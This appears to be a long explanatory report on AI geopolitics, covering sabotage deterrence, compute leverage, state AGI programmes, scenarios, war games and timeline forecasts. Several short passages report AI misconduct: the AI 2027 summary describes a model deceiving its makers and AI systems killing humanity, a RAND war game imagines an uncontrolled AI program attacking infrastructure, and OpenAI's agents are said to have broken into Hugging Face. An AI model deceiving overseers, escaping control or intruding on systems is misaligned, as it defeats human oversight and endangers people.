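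Mitre and Predd warn that a policy that helps with one problem can worsen another. For instance, a government that rushes to build a wonder weapon may frighten its rivals into attacking, and one that restricts access to models to keep terrorists from using them may slow adoption by its own companies.

### Would rivals sabotage a bid for dominance?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that fear of a decisive lead could produce stability. A state would see a rival's attempt to dominate through AI as a threat to its survival, and would sabotage the project before it succeeded. It could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb data centres. Because each state knows its rivals can do this, none would try to dominate. The paper calls this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after mutual assured destruction, the idea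 that nuclear powers don't attack each other because both would be destroyed.

A simple calculation shows when the threat is believable. Sabotage is worth its cost to the weaker state if

**q × s × L > C.**

Here q is the chance that the rival's project would give it dominance, s is the chance that sabotage would prevent this, L is the loss from being dominated, and C is what the attacker loses by attacking, including through retaliation. If L is 100, C is 10 and s is 50%, sabotage makes sense only when q is above 20%. Pruet and colleagues similarly conclude that when two countries differ in AI strength, the weaker one has little reason to attack if the benefits of AI arrive gradually, but may prefer to strike early if they arrive abruptly.

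Critics doubt that governments could estimate q or s well enough. Peter Wildeford's *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) questions whether a state could identify the right moment to act and whether its attack would stop the project for long. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals may not see the danger coming. Satellites can find a gigawatt data centre but can't show what its chips are computing. A developer could also spread a training run across several sites, and destroying any one of them wouldn't erase a better method. If a state learned of a breakthrough only afterwards, sabotage would come too late.

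The comparison with nuclear deterrence also has a serious flaw. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, but under the sabotage theory a state must attack first, on ambiguous evidence, against an opponent that may itself have nuclear weapons. The opponent may keep building if it doubts the threat, or hide its work if it takes the threat seriously.

Supporters can reply that deterrence needs only a credible risk of sabotage, not certain success. Data centres are exposed to attack. During the 2026 war with Iran, the Iranian military publicly threatened OpenAI's planned site in the United Arab Emirates, and by one estimate the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteenfold. The threat shows that states see AI infrastructure as a target in a war they are already fighting, but not that they would start a war to stop a training run.

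### Compute as leverage over other states

A country might also gain power from AI without having better weapons, by controlling the compute that others need. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, compares compute to oil. It suggests that a group of countries with even a single-digit percentage of the world's supply could do real harm to others by threatening to take that share offline. A country can stockpile oil, but it can't store AI services. If it rents them from abroad, a supplier could cut off its companies or armed forces in a crisis.

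A country that hosts a data centre has some bargaining power because it can tax and inspect the site, require the operator to keep data in the country or work with local partners, and shut the site down. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge that the owner keeps much of the control. A Microsoft data centre in Kenya, for example, runs on imported chips, and its models soon fall behind without updates from their developers. Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's AI compute, so some of what looks like American leverage belongs to a company whose interests may differ from the US government's.

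Leverage also requires customers to depend heavily on the service and have no good substitute. If foreign AI supported 5% of a country's output and nothing could replace it, losing it for a year could cut GDP by as much as 5%, a severe recession. But most firms have not yet seen AI affect their productivity, so most economies could lose it today with little damage. Open-weight models further weaken the threat of a cutoff, because a government with its own chips can run them without the developer's permission. The best open-weight models trail the best closed models by only a few months on cyber tasks and, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, cost much less to run. A full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus models but an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

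Threats to cut off supply can also drive customers away. CNAS expects the country that leads in supplying compute to have great influence over the rules for its use, but warns that relying heavily on restrictions could alienate allies and encourage rival suppliers. Some European companies already want alternatives to American compute. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, has called dependence on technology developed abroad a question of national security and democratic power. Compute probably gives the United States considerable influence over smaller countries for now. It has given the United States less influence over China, because Beijing has restricted purchases of American chips.

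### Why adoption may matter more than invention

All these arguments give great weight to having the best models or the most chips. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, reaches a different conclusion in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), which examines why some countries pulled ahead economically during three industrial revolutions. Ding finds that widespread use of *general-purpose technologies*, which can improve work in many industries, mattered more than dominance of a new, fast-growing industry, the usual explanation.

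In the first industrial revolution, Britain benefited more from spreading machinery across its economy than from dominating the cotton trade. It had more people than France who could build, adapt and repair machines, although France had excellent scientists. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the largest industrial power by adopting machine tools and standardised parts in many industries, helped by a broad supply of mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japan gained a large share of the electronics and memory-chip markets. Many Americans expected it to overtake the United States, but their country made wider use of computers and stayed ahead.

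By this theory, a country needs many competent engineers and organisations able to change, as well as a few brilliant inventors. China's plan to put AI into most factories and offices could therefore affect its power more than whether its models trail by four months or eight. But Ding has also argued that China is better at producing new technology than at spreading it, so an adoption target doesn't guarantee success.

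Three historical cases can't establish a general law, especially since other factors, such as the size of the American market, also favoured the winners. Ding's theory concerns economic leadership over decades, and a short war could end before broad productivity mattered. AI might also spread unusually fast if it can do some of the engineering needed to adopt it. A company needed electricians to rewire its factory for electric motors, but a capable AI agent may be able to write much of the software that connects it to a company's systems.

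Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University expect slow adoption to limit AI too. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish the invention of new methods from the development of useful products and from the changes people and organisations must make before they benefit. Factory owners took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric power because they had to redesign their buildings and production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in 2024, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

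They also distinguish what a system can do from how much power people give it. A model that writes excellent battle plans has no effect until officers trust it and connect it to real forces, and they may reasonably refuse while its mistakes could be fatal. Competition can make armies less cautious, but those that rush to use unreliable systems may end up worse off. On this view, governments should prepare to withstand attacks and accidents rather than rely on staying ahead for their security.

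The economic evidence from 2026 mostly fits this account. AI companies' revenue has grown very fast, but few firms report higher productivity. Cybersecurity fits it less well. An attacker doesn't need to redesign a factory or ask a regulator for permission, and a model can make thousands of attempts at little cost. In AISI's tests, models went from a few successes on a weakly defended network to complete success on a hardened one within eight months. Pruet and colleagues describe this kind of progress as "spiky", meaning extraordinary ability in narrow areas. It could give states a sudden advantage in cyber operations while the economy changes slowly.

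Compute remains important even when AI is widely adopted. Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, told the newsletter Faster, Please! that the United States and China are competing on frontier models, domestic adoption, exports and their societies' ability to withstand disruption. Like CNAS, Fedasiuk thinks compute will stay central because running good models for many users takes so many chips. To benefit most from adoption, a country may therefore need plenty of inference capacity, even if another country trains the best model.

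### What each view implies for the 2030s

The writers rarely give dates, so most of the predictions in the table are inferences from their premises.

| View | What to expect from 2030 to 2040 | Supporting evidence | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lead is decisive | One state gains years of progress on its rivals within months and can overcome their main defences | The capability gap widens quickly, and new weapons enter service within a year or two | Rivals catch up in months, or better models don't lead to better weapons |
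| Sabotage prevents dominance | States attack large AI projects or agree to inspections, and no bid for dominance succeeds | Governments announce clear limits and enforce them | A state openly passes the supposed danger point and rivals do nothing |
| Compute gives leverage | Suppliers win concessions from countries that rely on their data centres and chips | A threat to cut off access changes a government's policy | Customers switch to other suppliers or open-weight models |
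| Adoption decides | Power shifts over decades towards countries that use AI widely, whoever invented it | Productivity follows adoption and skills more closely than model rankings | The country with the best models gains most despite poor adoption |
| AI is a normal technology | AI is common by 2040, but organisations are still adapting and no state gains sudden dominance | Years pass between new capabilities and their full use | AI takes over whole industries or military functions within a few years |

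More than one of these could happen. A country might gain a large but temporary advantage in cyber operations in 2030 and still lose economic ground to a rival that uses AI more widely by 2040.

An early test may come during 2027, when the NCSC expects open-weight models to reach the cyber capability of the Astra models. Many governments and criminal groups could then use that capability without help from a frontier developer. If the major powers still achieve far more, intelligence, access and organisation probably matter more than the model. If small groups begin to do damage that only major powers could do before, the model matters a great deal, but the country that built it first will have had little time to benefit from its lead.

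## State-led AI programmes: historical comparisons, scenarios and war games

Governments have so far helped private AI companies much more than they have directed them. Some writers expect this to change within a few years because they think states will see advanced AI as they once saw the atomic bomb and will want to run its development themselves. No country has publicly started such a programme, so the evidence comes from older crash programmes, calculations of what a new one could buy, and scenarios and war games about how governments might behave.

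### Predictions and proposals

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Its chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* assumes that the largest training clusters will keep growing about threefold a year.

| Year | H100-equivalents in the largest cluster | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 million | 1 gigawatt | tens of billions of dollars |
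| 2028 | 10 million | 10 gigawatts | hundreds of billions |
| 2030 | 100 million | 100 gigawatts | over $1 trillion |

Aschenbrenner's figures for 2026 have held up well, since Colossus 2 has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents and 1.2 gigawatts of power. His 2030 cluster would need more than a fifth of US electricity production, but he probably overestimated its electricity needs by assuming that chips would hardly get more efficient. If the records for computing capacity and power at a single site keep growing at their recent pace, the largest site will pass 100 million H100-equivalents by late 2030 and need about 35 gigawatts.

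Even that may be too much to build in time. Aschenbrenner wanted to use natural gas and thought developers could build the plants in about two years. Dubach credits him in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* with recognising early that power would be the main constraint, but reports that waits for the largest gas turbines have reached six years.

Another chapter, *IV. The Project*, predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will have some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. Aschenbrenner expects alarm to grow until a shock forces the government to act. A model might hack a critical system, for instance, or officials might discover Chinese spies in American laboratories. The leading laboratories would then merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers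 would move to a secure site.

A shock of roughly this kind occurred in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but Washington responded with a voluntary accord and a task force. This counts against the prediction, though governments can be slow and then change course quickly. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi at first received only $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale effort didn't begin until December 1941. In March 2020, Congress went from doing little about Covid to approving spending of more than 10% of GDP within weeks.

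The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a similar proposal in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners approved. Its first of 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission wanted the government to be able to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others.

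The US-China commission's recommendation for an AGI programme included no budget or deadline. Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) describes a broad bipartisan desire to outcompete China, but Congress has not created the programme. The nearest equivalent, the Genesis Mission, is far smaller and relies on companies' own technology.

Supporters of a larger government role also argue that private companies can't protect their work. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every US frontier laboratory, and argues that this makes the present arrangement too dangerous. The claim of penetration is plausible given the value of the models, but the public can't check it.

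### Manhattan and Apollo by today's standards

The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost only 0.4% of American GDP in their most expensive years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) gives 0.8% for Apollo's peak because it counts all of NASA's budget, though the Congressional Research Service's spending figures would put NASA nearer 0.6%.

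Berg and Ho calculated in mid-2025 that 0.4% of US GDP was about $122 billion and 0.8% about $244 billion. The economy has since grown, at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026 according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). With inflation included, US GDP is now probably about $33 trillion a year. The comparison below uses that figure.

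| Programme | Share of US GDP in its peak year | Same share of today's GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 0.4% | about $130 billion |
| Apollo | 0.4% | about $130 billion |
| All of NASA during Apollo | 0.8% | about $260 billion |
| Federal energy research after the 1970s oil crises | 0.1% | about $33 billion |
| Four big hyperscalers' capex in 2026, for comparison | about 2.2% | $720–740 billion |

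Four companies are therefore spending more than five times the share of national output that the Manhattan Project did at its peak, although some of their money goes abroad or isn't for AI. In 2008 dollars, the whole Manhattan Project cost about $22 billion and all of Apollo about $98 billion. Together they cost roughly $180 billion in today's money, less than the four companies spent in the third quarter of 2026.

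### What a national project could add

Berg and Ho estimated how large a training run the US government could organise if it spent as much of GDP as NASA did at its peak and pooled private companies' chips. They made two calculations:

1. **From a budget.** The government spends $244 billion a year for three years, with four fifths going on hardware. Each dollar buys 30% more computing speed every year. If all the chips then trained one model for 100 days, they would complete a run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.
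2. **From chip sales.** Nvidia's sales continue on trend and the project takes over most of the American stock, about 27 million H100-equivalents. Berg and Ho put the resulting run at about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If training achieves 40% of the chips' 8-bit speed, as in Epoch AI's 2024 study, the figure is closer to 1.9 × 10²⁹.

The overall estimate is a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, two years ahead of trend. The lead is smaller if training runs grow fivefold a year from Grok 4, because they would reach that size in spring 2029 anyway.

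Electricity supply would not necessarily prevent such a run. Berg and Ho calculate that the cluster would need 7.4 gigawatts, less than the 8.8 gigawatts of newly planned American gas plants due to open in 2027. The government could direct equipment and electricity to the project under the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders first. But a single site this large would be about six times the size of Colossus 2, and Epoch AI notes that Meta's Hyperion site needs four to five years to reach a little over 1.5 gigawatts. Developers also have to test their methods on runs of intermediate size, and extra money does little to shorten that work.

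Private companies have since bought chips faster than Berg and Ho expected. If the world has about 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and 72% of them are in the United States, the US total is about 38 million, well above the 27 million they projected for the end of 2027. Those 38 million could complete a training run of about 2.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. A government that wanted a much larger run would therefore get more compute by taking control of existing chips than by matching the Apollo programme's budget.

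Berg and Ho estimate that pooling chips would by itself make the largest project four or five times as big and bring progress forward by about a year. But companies already use those chips to serve customers. If OpenAI and Anthropic went without any customers for 100 days, they would lose about $30 billion in revenue, and cloud companies would lose much more. A project could avoid most of these losses by taking only a quarter of the chips, but some developers already have nearly that many.

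### Where the comparison fails

The Manhattan Project and Apollo created technologies that had few private buyers. As the Congressional Research Service points out, the government was the customer, so it didn't matter whether a bomb or a moon rocket could earn a profit. AI companies already have millions of customers and are spending their own and their investors' money to reach much the same goal as a state programme would. Public money could replace private money instead of adding to it, especially if a government project made investors doubt they would be allowed to keep their returns.

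The older programmes also had clear goals. A test could show whether a bomb worked, but experts could argue for years about whether a system has reached AGI. Officials could therefore struggle to decide when to stop, and contractors would have a reason to claim success early or ask for more money. Even with a clear goal, the Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion (not adjusted for inflation), almost 15 times the original estimate.

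American energy research after the oil crises may be a better comparison than either. Its goals sometimes conflicted, and its success depended on private buyers. The government founded the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to support projects that industry thought too risky, but oil prices fell and the corporation closed in 1986. An AI programme could likewise spend years on one technical approach that cheaper methods make obsolete.

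In 2024, Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered* questioned whether AGI would need enormous facilities and predicted that the next large models would disappoint. Progress since then hasn't supported that prediction. The doubt about facilities is harder to dismiss, because reasoning training let GPT-5 outperform a model that had probably used more training compute. If a small cluster were enough to build AGI, a government would find it harder to justify merging the companies and much harder to stop rivals from catching up.

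Critics of Aschenbrenner's prediction add that electricity, aircraft and the internet were all vital to military power, yet the US government left most of their development to private companies. A reader replying to *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* argues that those industries had no single step that was both difficult and easy to monitor. Nuclear weapons have such a step, because enriching uranium takes large, specialised plants, and the reader thinks AI has one too, in huge training clusters. This makes government control feasible but not necessary, since a state could instead use that step to inspect or license private companies.

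### From contracts to nationalisation

A government project could take several legal forms, and they differ greatly in how much control the state gains.

| Form | What the government controls | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contracts | The services it buys | Quick, and companies keep competing | A company can refuse the terms |
| Priority orders | Who gets scarce equipment first | Speeds up chosen projects without buying companies | Other buyers wait longer |
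| Joint venture or merger | The direction of a shared project | Pools chips and researchers | Removes competition and repeats one project's mistakes everywhere |
| Government-owned site run by companies | The buildings, secrets and results | Combines state security with private skills | Needs large public budgets and takes time to set up |
| Nationalisation | The companies themselves | Gives the state the most direct authority | Costs a great deal and may drive away staff and customers |

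Aschenbrenner thinks contracts or a joint venture are more likely than literal nationalisation. The government might treat AI laboratories as it treats Boeing or Lockheed Martin, private companies whose military work it closely controls. Boeing built the B-29 bomber, in a programme that cost more than the atomic bomb's, and later used its experience with military aircraft to build the 707 airliner. Aschenbrenner expects companies to return to civilian uses of the most advanced AI once the most dangerous period is over.

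The Manhattan Project mixed public ownership with private management. The government owned the plutonium works at Hanford, but the chemical company DuPont built and ran them. This arrangement would suit AI better than a new state laboratory, because very few people outside AI companies know how to train a frontier model.

Full nationalisation would face legal and financial obstacles. President Truman tried to take over the steel mills during the Korean War, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that he needed authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes. Buying OpenAI alone at its recent valuation of nearly $1.4 trillion would cost about 4% of GDP, ten times the Manhattan Project's share in its peak year.

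The strongest argument for closer state control is security. A state can vet employees, guard buildings and share secret intelligence about attackers in ways that no company can. But state control doesn't guarantee secrecy. Klaus Fuchs, a Manhattan Project physicist at Los Alamos, passed the project's secrets to the Soviet Union. Strict security rules could also exclude many of the foreign researchers American laboratories rely on. The government could require much better security as a condition of its contracts without taking over the companies.

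Aschenbrenner's other main argument is that very advanced AI would be a military weapon, and that no chief executive should command one. In his view, courts, elections and the armed forces' traditions restrain a government better than a company's board could restrain its leader. But secrecy can weaken those restraints. During the Manhattan Project, the War Department discouraged members of Congress from asking questions, and congressional leaders effectively gave it a blank cheque while knowing almost nothing about the work.

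Government control could make AI development safer or more dangerous. The managers of a single national project could delay a risky training run without worrying that a domestic competitor would overtake them. They would still worry about China, and a publicly announced race could lead Beijing to start its own project or consider sabotage. Aschenbrenner isn't confident that a government would handle these choices well, and argues only that startups would probably do worse.

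### What scenarios and war games can show

A scenario describes one possible future in detail. It can reveal that two plans conflict, or that an organisation has no plan for an event that might well happen. The detail also makes the scenario more convincing than it should be. If a scenario depends on ten developments in sequence, each with an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have occurred, it has only about an 11% chance of coming true.

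War games add people who make decisions and respond to one another. They are good at revealing misunderstandings, and options the designers overlooked. They can't show how likely war or an agreement is, because the rules limit what players can do and nobody suffers real losses. Forty games with the same rules are much weaker evidence than forty independent crises would be.

### AI 2027

The most widely discussed scenario is *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and colleagues at the AI Futures Project. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates programming early in 2027 and then most AI research, and progress becomes much faster within months. *AI 2027* assumes that the world's AI compute grows by a factor of about 2.25 a year and reaches 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, with the leading company holding 15–20% of it. Chip sales suggest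 that the world is slightly ahead of this path, on course for over 130 million by then.

The scenario depends on state action as well as compute. In mid-2026, China brings its leading AI researchers into one national project and begins moving chips to a guarded site beside a nuclear power station. In early 2027, its spies steal OpenBrain's best model. The US government tightens security at the company but leaves it in private hands. After a leak reveals that the newest model may be deceiving its makers, officials and company leaders have to decide together whether to continue.

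The story then has two endings. In one, they keep racing and AI systems eventually kill humanity. In the other, they slow down, and the president uses the Defense Production Act to transfer other American companies' chips to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. Humans survive, but a small committee holds extraordinary power.

In early 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues graded their predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of their qualitative predictions were on track. The predictions about governments look weaker so far. There is no public sign that China has merged its AI companies or concentrated their chips at one site, and its plans put more emphasis on spreading AI through the economy. A secret project is possible, but moving so many chips would be hard to hide.

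### The OECD scenarios for 2030

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) presents four scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and describes all four as plausible. The scenarios cover a range of outcomes, unlike *AI 2027*, which tells one story.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | What leads there | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
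| Progress stalls | Do some tasks that take people hours, but unreliably | Returns shrink, investment falls or important inputs run short | Airliner speeds after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Work as useful assistants on longer computer tasks | Scaling and new methods bring smaller gains | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Complete many professional computer tasks that take people a month | Compute, data and methods keep improving | Moore's law, the steady growth in chips' computing power |
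| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at mental work | AI contributes more and more to its own development | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

By late 2026, AI had gone beyond the first scenario on tasks with easily checked answers, since GPT-6 Astra can reportedly complete work that takes a person a week. Task length has to double a little more than twice to reach a month. That would take until the end of 2027 if it doubles every seven months, or until early 2031 if it doubles every 26 months. But the third scenario covers much more than coding and mathematics, so a model could pass the one-month mark in METR's tests and still fall short of that scenario.

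None of the OECD's four pathways includes a government project, a war or an agreed pause. Investors, engineers and scientific discoveries determine the outcome in all of them. The pathways are therefore useful for thinking about how fast AI might improve, but a government can't use them to judge the effects of its own intervention.

### How Europe 2031 divides the world's compute

*Europe 2031*, a scenario about Europe's place in an AI-driven world, deals more directly with what states can change. Its *Compute Forecast* estimates that AI computing capacity will rise from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031. It reports that the AI Futures Project had originally expected 435 gigawatts by 2030, and attributes the lower figure mainly to a shortage of the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light.

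About 700 of these machines are forecast to exist by 2031. If all of them made only AI chips, they could produce enough chips for 780–870 gigawatts of capacity from 2026 onwards. If they spent half their time on AI chips, the total would be 390–430 gigawatts, so the central estimate already depends on AI taking a large part of the world's most advanced chipmaking. Annual growth in capacity slows from about 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold in 2031.

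In the default scenario, the United States has a little under 70% of capacity in 2031, China about 15%, Europe about 5% and everyone else about 11%. Measuring capacity in gigawatts overstates China's share of computing power, because its chips do less work per watt. In an alternative scenario, European governments decide in 2026 to build much more, and Europe's share reaches 15%. Most of that gain comes out of the US share, and the world total barely changes because factories are already making chips almost as fast as they can.

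This seriously limits any national programme. If chip factories are the bottleneck, a government that spends more on data centres only gets a larger share of the world's chips. It can raise the total only by paying for factories, memory and lithography machines, which take years to build. The European total also depends on companies completing most of the sites they have announced, and *Europe 2031* acknowledges that some may never be built.

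### War games about AI

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game about competition to build advanced AI. Teams represent leading AI companies and the American and Chinese governments. In each round they choose research priorities and policies, and may negotiate, spy on one another or start a conflict. A facilitator decides what happens, using dice where success is uncertain. The technologies that teams develop open up new choices.

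Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues described 43 games in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Races between teams often made the situation less stable. Governments and companies found it hard to agree on shared aims, and cyberattacks frequently affected who was ahead. Players reached international agreements but struggled to make them last. Unexpected crises could change a game's direction. The findings rely on the facilitators' observations, and people who choose to play may already worry about AI races.

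RAND's exercises cover a shorter period, the first hours and days of an emergency. In its *Robot Insurgency* scenario, players act as the president's senior security advisers after cyberattacks on American infrastructure have killed people. At first they don't know whether a hostile state, a criminal group or an AI system outside human control is responsible. Their choices depended heavily on the answer, because retaliation might deter a government but would not stop an uncontrolled program.

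The players wanted faster technical analysis, infrastructure that could keep working during an attack, and established ways to contact other governments. All three would help whether private companies or the state built the most advanced AI. The American and Chinese governments have since agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

### A Taiwan crisis

A war over Taiwan or a blockade of the island would be the most serious shock to the chip supply. TSMC makes the main AI chips for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, mostly in Taiwan. Its Arizona factory began producing Nvidia's Blackwell chips in 2025, but they still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging. Other manufacturers would need years to replace TSMC's output.

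War games suggest that Taiwan's chip supply would stop even if a Chinese invasion failed. In 2023 CSIS published the results of a war game that simulated an invasion 24 times. Taiwan, the United States and Japan defeated the invasion in most runs, but they lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft, and the war devastated Taiwan's economy. A blockade could stop the chip factories without damaging them, because Taiwan imports almost all its fuel and stores less than two weeks' supply of the natural gas that generates much of its electricity.

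Existing data centres elsewhere would keep running, so AI services wouldn't disappear. The United States would keep about 38 million H100-equivalents but could add few more. Huawei would suffer less from the loss of TSMC because it is already moving to SMIC's factories. At its 2026 rate of 880,000 H100-equivalents a year, though, it would need more than 40 years to match the American stock. The gap would narrow faster than this suggests as American chips aged and Chinese factories expanded.

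A freeze in chip supply could make America's existing advantage last longer. At the current pace of progress, a sevenfold advantage in chips gives a lead of about nine months. If methods were the only thing improving, at threefold a year, the same advantage would give a lead of about 21 months. Both countries would progress much more slowly, and methods might improve by less than threefold a year without new chips for experiments.

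Aschenbrenner thinks it is more important to have data centres in the United States than chip factories. He compares foreign factories to foreign uranium deposits, and foreign data centres to nuclear weapons stored abroad. The uranium comparison underestimates the danger of a long crisis. A country can stockpile uranium for decades, but AI chips lose much of their value in about five years, so the country would need a steady supply of new ones.

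A Taiwan crisis would also give Washington its strongest reason to take control of AI, as Berg and Ho note, but it would make a large new project harder to equip with chips. The government could ration the chips already in the country among the armed forces, the laboratories and everyone else. It could concentrate them on a few training runs, but that would leave less computing power for other users.

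## Surveys, forecasting platforms and how earlier forecasts fared

Surveys and forecasting platforms, unlike war games, collect dates and probabilities that anyone can later compare with events. Their central estimates of when AI will be able to do most human work range from about 2030 to the end of the century, even though all respondents can see the same growth in compute.

### What forecasters expect

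The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from the April–May wave of a panel survey of AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters* (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments). The panel has about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both this wave and the first one in 2025. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050. People often quote this date without the condition, but including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, the answers imply about a 40% chance by 2050 and a 50% chance only by around 2057.

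Since 2016, the research project AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the newest round. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), respondents answered in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026. About 10% of those invited replied. The sample probably has too few researchers from frontier companies, which now publish less at those venues.

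The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, forecasts a narrower milestone called the *Automated Coder*. A leading AI company has an Automated Coder when it would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project's August 2026 update has three authors, and the forecast below is from one of them, Brendan Halstead.

The table also includes Metaculus, a forecasting website open to anyone, and two smaller sources. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews. Scott Alexander gives his own views in *My AI Opinions*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

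| Forecaster and date | What has to exist | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of those tasks, at no more than 5 times the cost | 2050, if it happens by 2100 | 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 |
| The same, superforecasters | The same | 2047, on the same condition | not given |
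| AI Impacts, 1,580 researchers, December 2024 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | see below |
| The same survey | Machines that can take over every occupation | 2098 | see below |
| Metaculus, about 1,900 forecasters, July 2026 | One system that can, among other things, pass a long Turing test and assemble a complicated model car | October 2032 | not given |
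| Cybernews, 103 researchers, October 2026 | AI that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person | 3–5 years away | 22% say it exists already |
| Scott Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | 25% by 2027, 75% by 2045 |
| AI Futures Project, Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder | before 2030 | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |

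### Why the dates differ by decades

Definitions account for much of the range. The two AI Impacts questions should have nearly the same answer, because an occupation is a collection of tasks, and machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Yet the dates are 56 years apart, and Portfolio reports that the researchers can't fully explain the gap. Perhaps "occupation" makes people think of a nurse or a judge and imagine obstacles that "task" doesn't bring to mind. The previous round had an even larger gap, and thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called it "full of contradictions".

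AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* therefore recommends against quoting a single year. Its reanalysis of the previous round, from 2023, combines both questions and gives a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That range is too wide to be much help in planning a power station, but it represents the 2023 answers better than any single year would.

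Survey results also depend on who answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their own field. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts explained about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty explained the other half.

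People who agree on the definition and the compute trend can also disagree about what compute will achieve. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* describes an Epoch AI model that uses scaling laws to estimate how much compute transformative AI would need, then extends past trends to estimate when developers will have that much. With its default inputs, the model gives a median date of 2036 and a 70% chance by 2050. Epoch AI's staff didn't treat these results as their overall view. In the Cybernews survey, 52% of researchers thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, while 19% thought current methods were enough. If the first group is right, more compute might bring the breakthrough sooner by allowing more experiments, but compute trends can't predict when it will come. Two thirds of the respondents thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, so at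 least 18% must have thought both this and that AGI would need a breakthrough.

The AI Futures Project has early dates largely because it expects AI to speed up its own development. Its August update starts from *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. In the simplest version, uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate, so

**time to Automated Coder = D × log₂[(U\* − 1) / (U − 1)]**

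U is today's uplift, U\* is the uplift at which the milestone arrives, and D is the doubling time. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates are 2 for U, 20 for U\* and five months for D, which put the milestone 21 months after August 2026, in about May 2028. If today's uplift is 1.04, roughly the lowest value he considers plausible, the milestone arrives after 44 months, in spring 2030. The date therefore moves by two years depending on how much engineers gain from AI today, which is hard to measure and which they probably overestimate.

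The project's two other methods extrapolate time horizons and the leading developer's revenue. All three methods give similar dates. Kokotajlo finds this somewhat reassuring, but the same people chose the parameters for all three, and the project concedes that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

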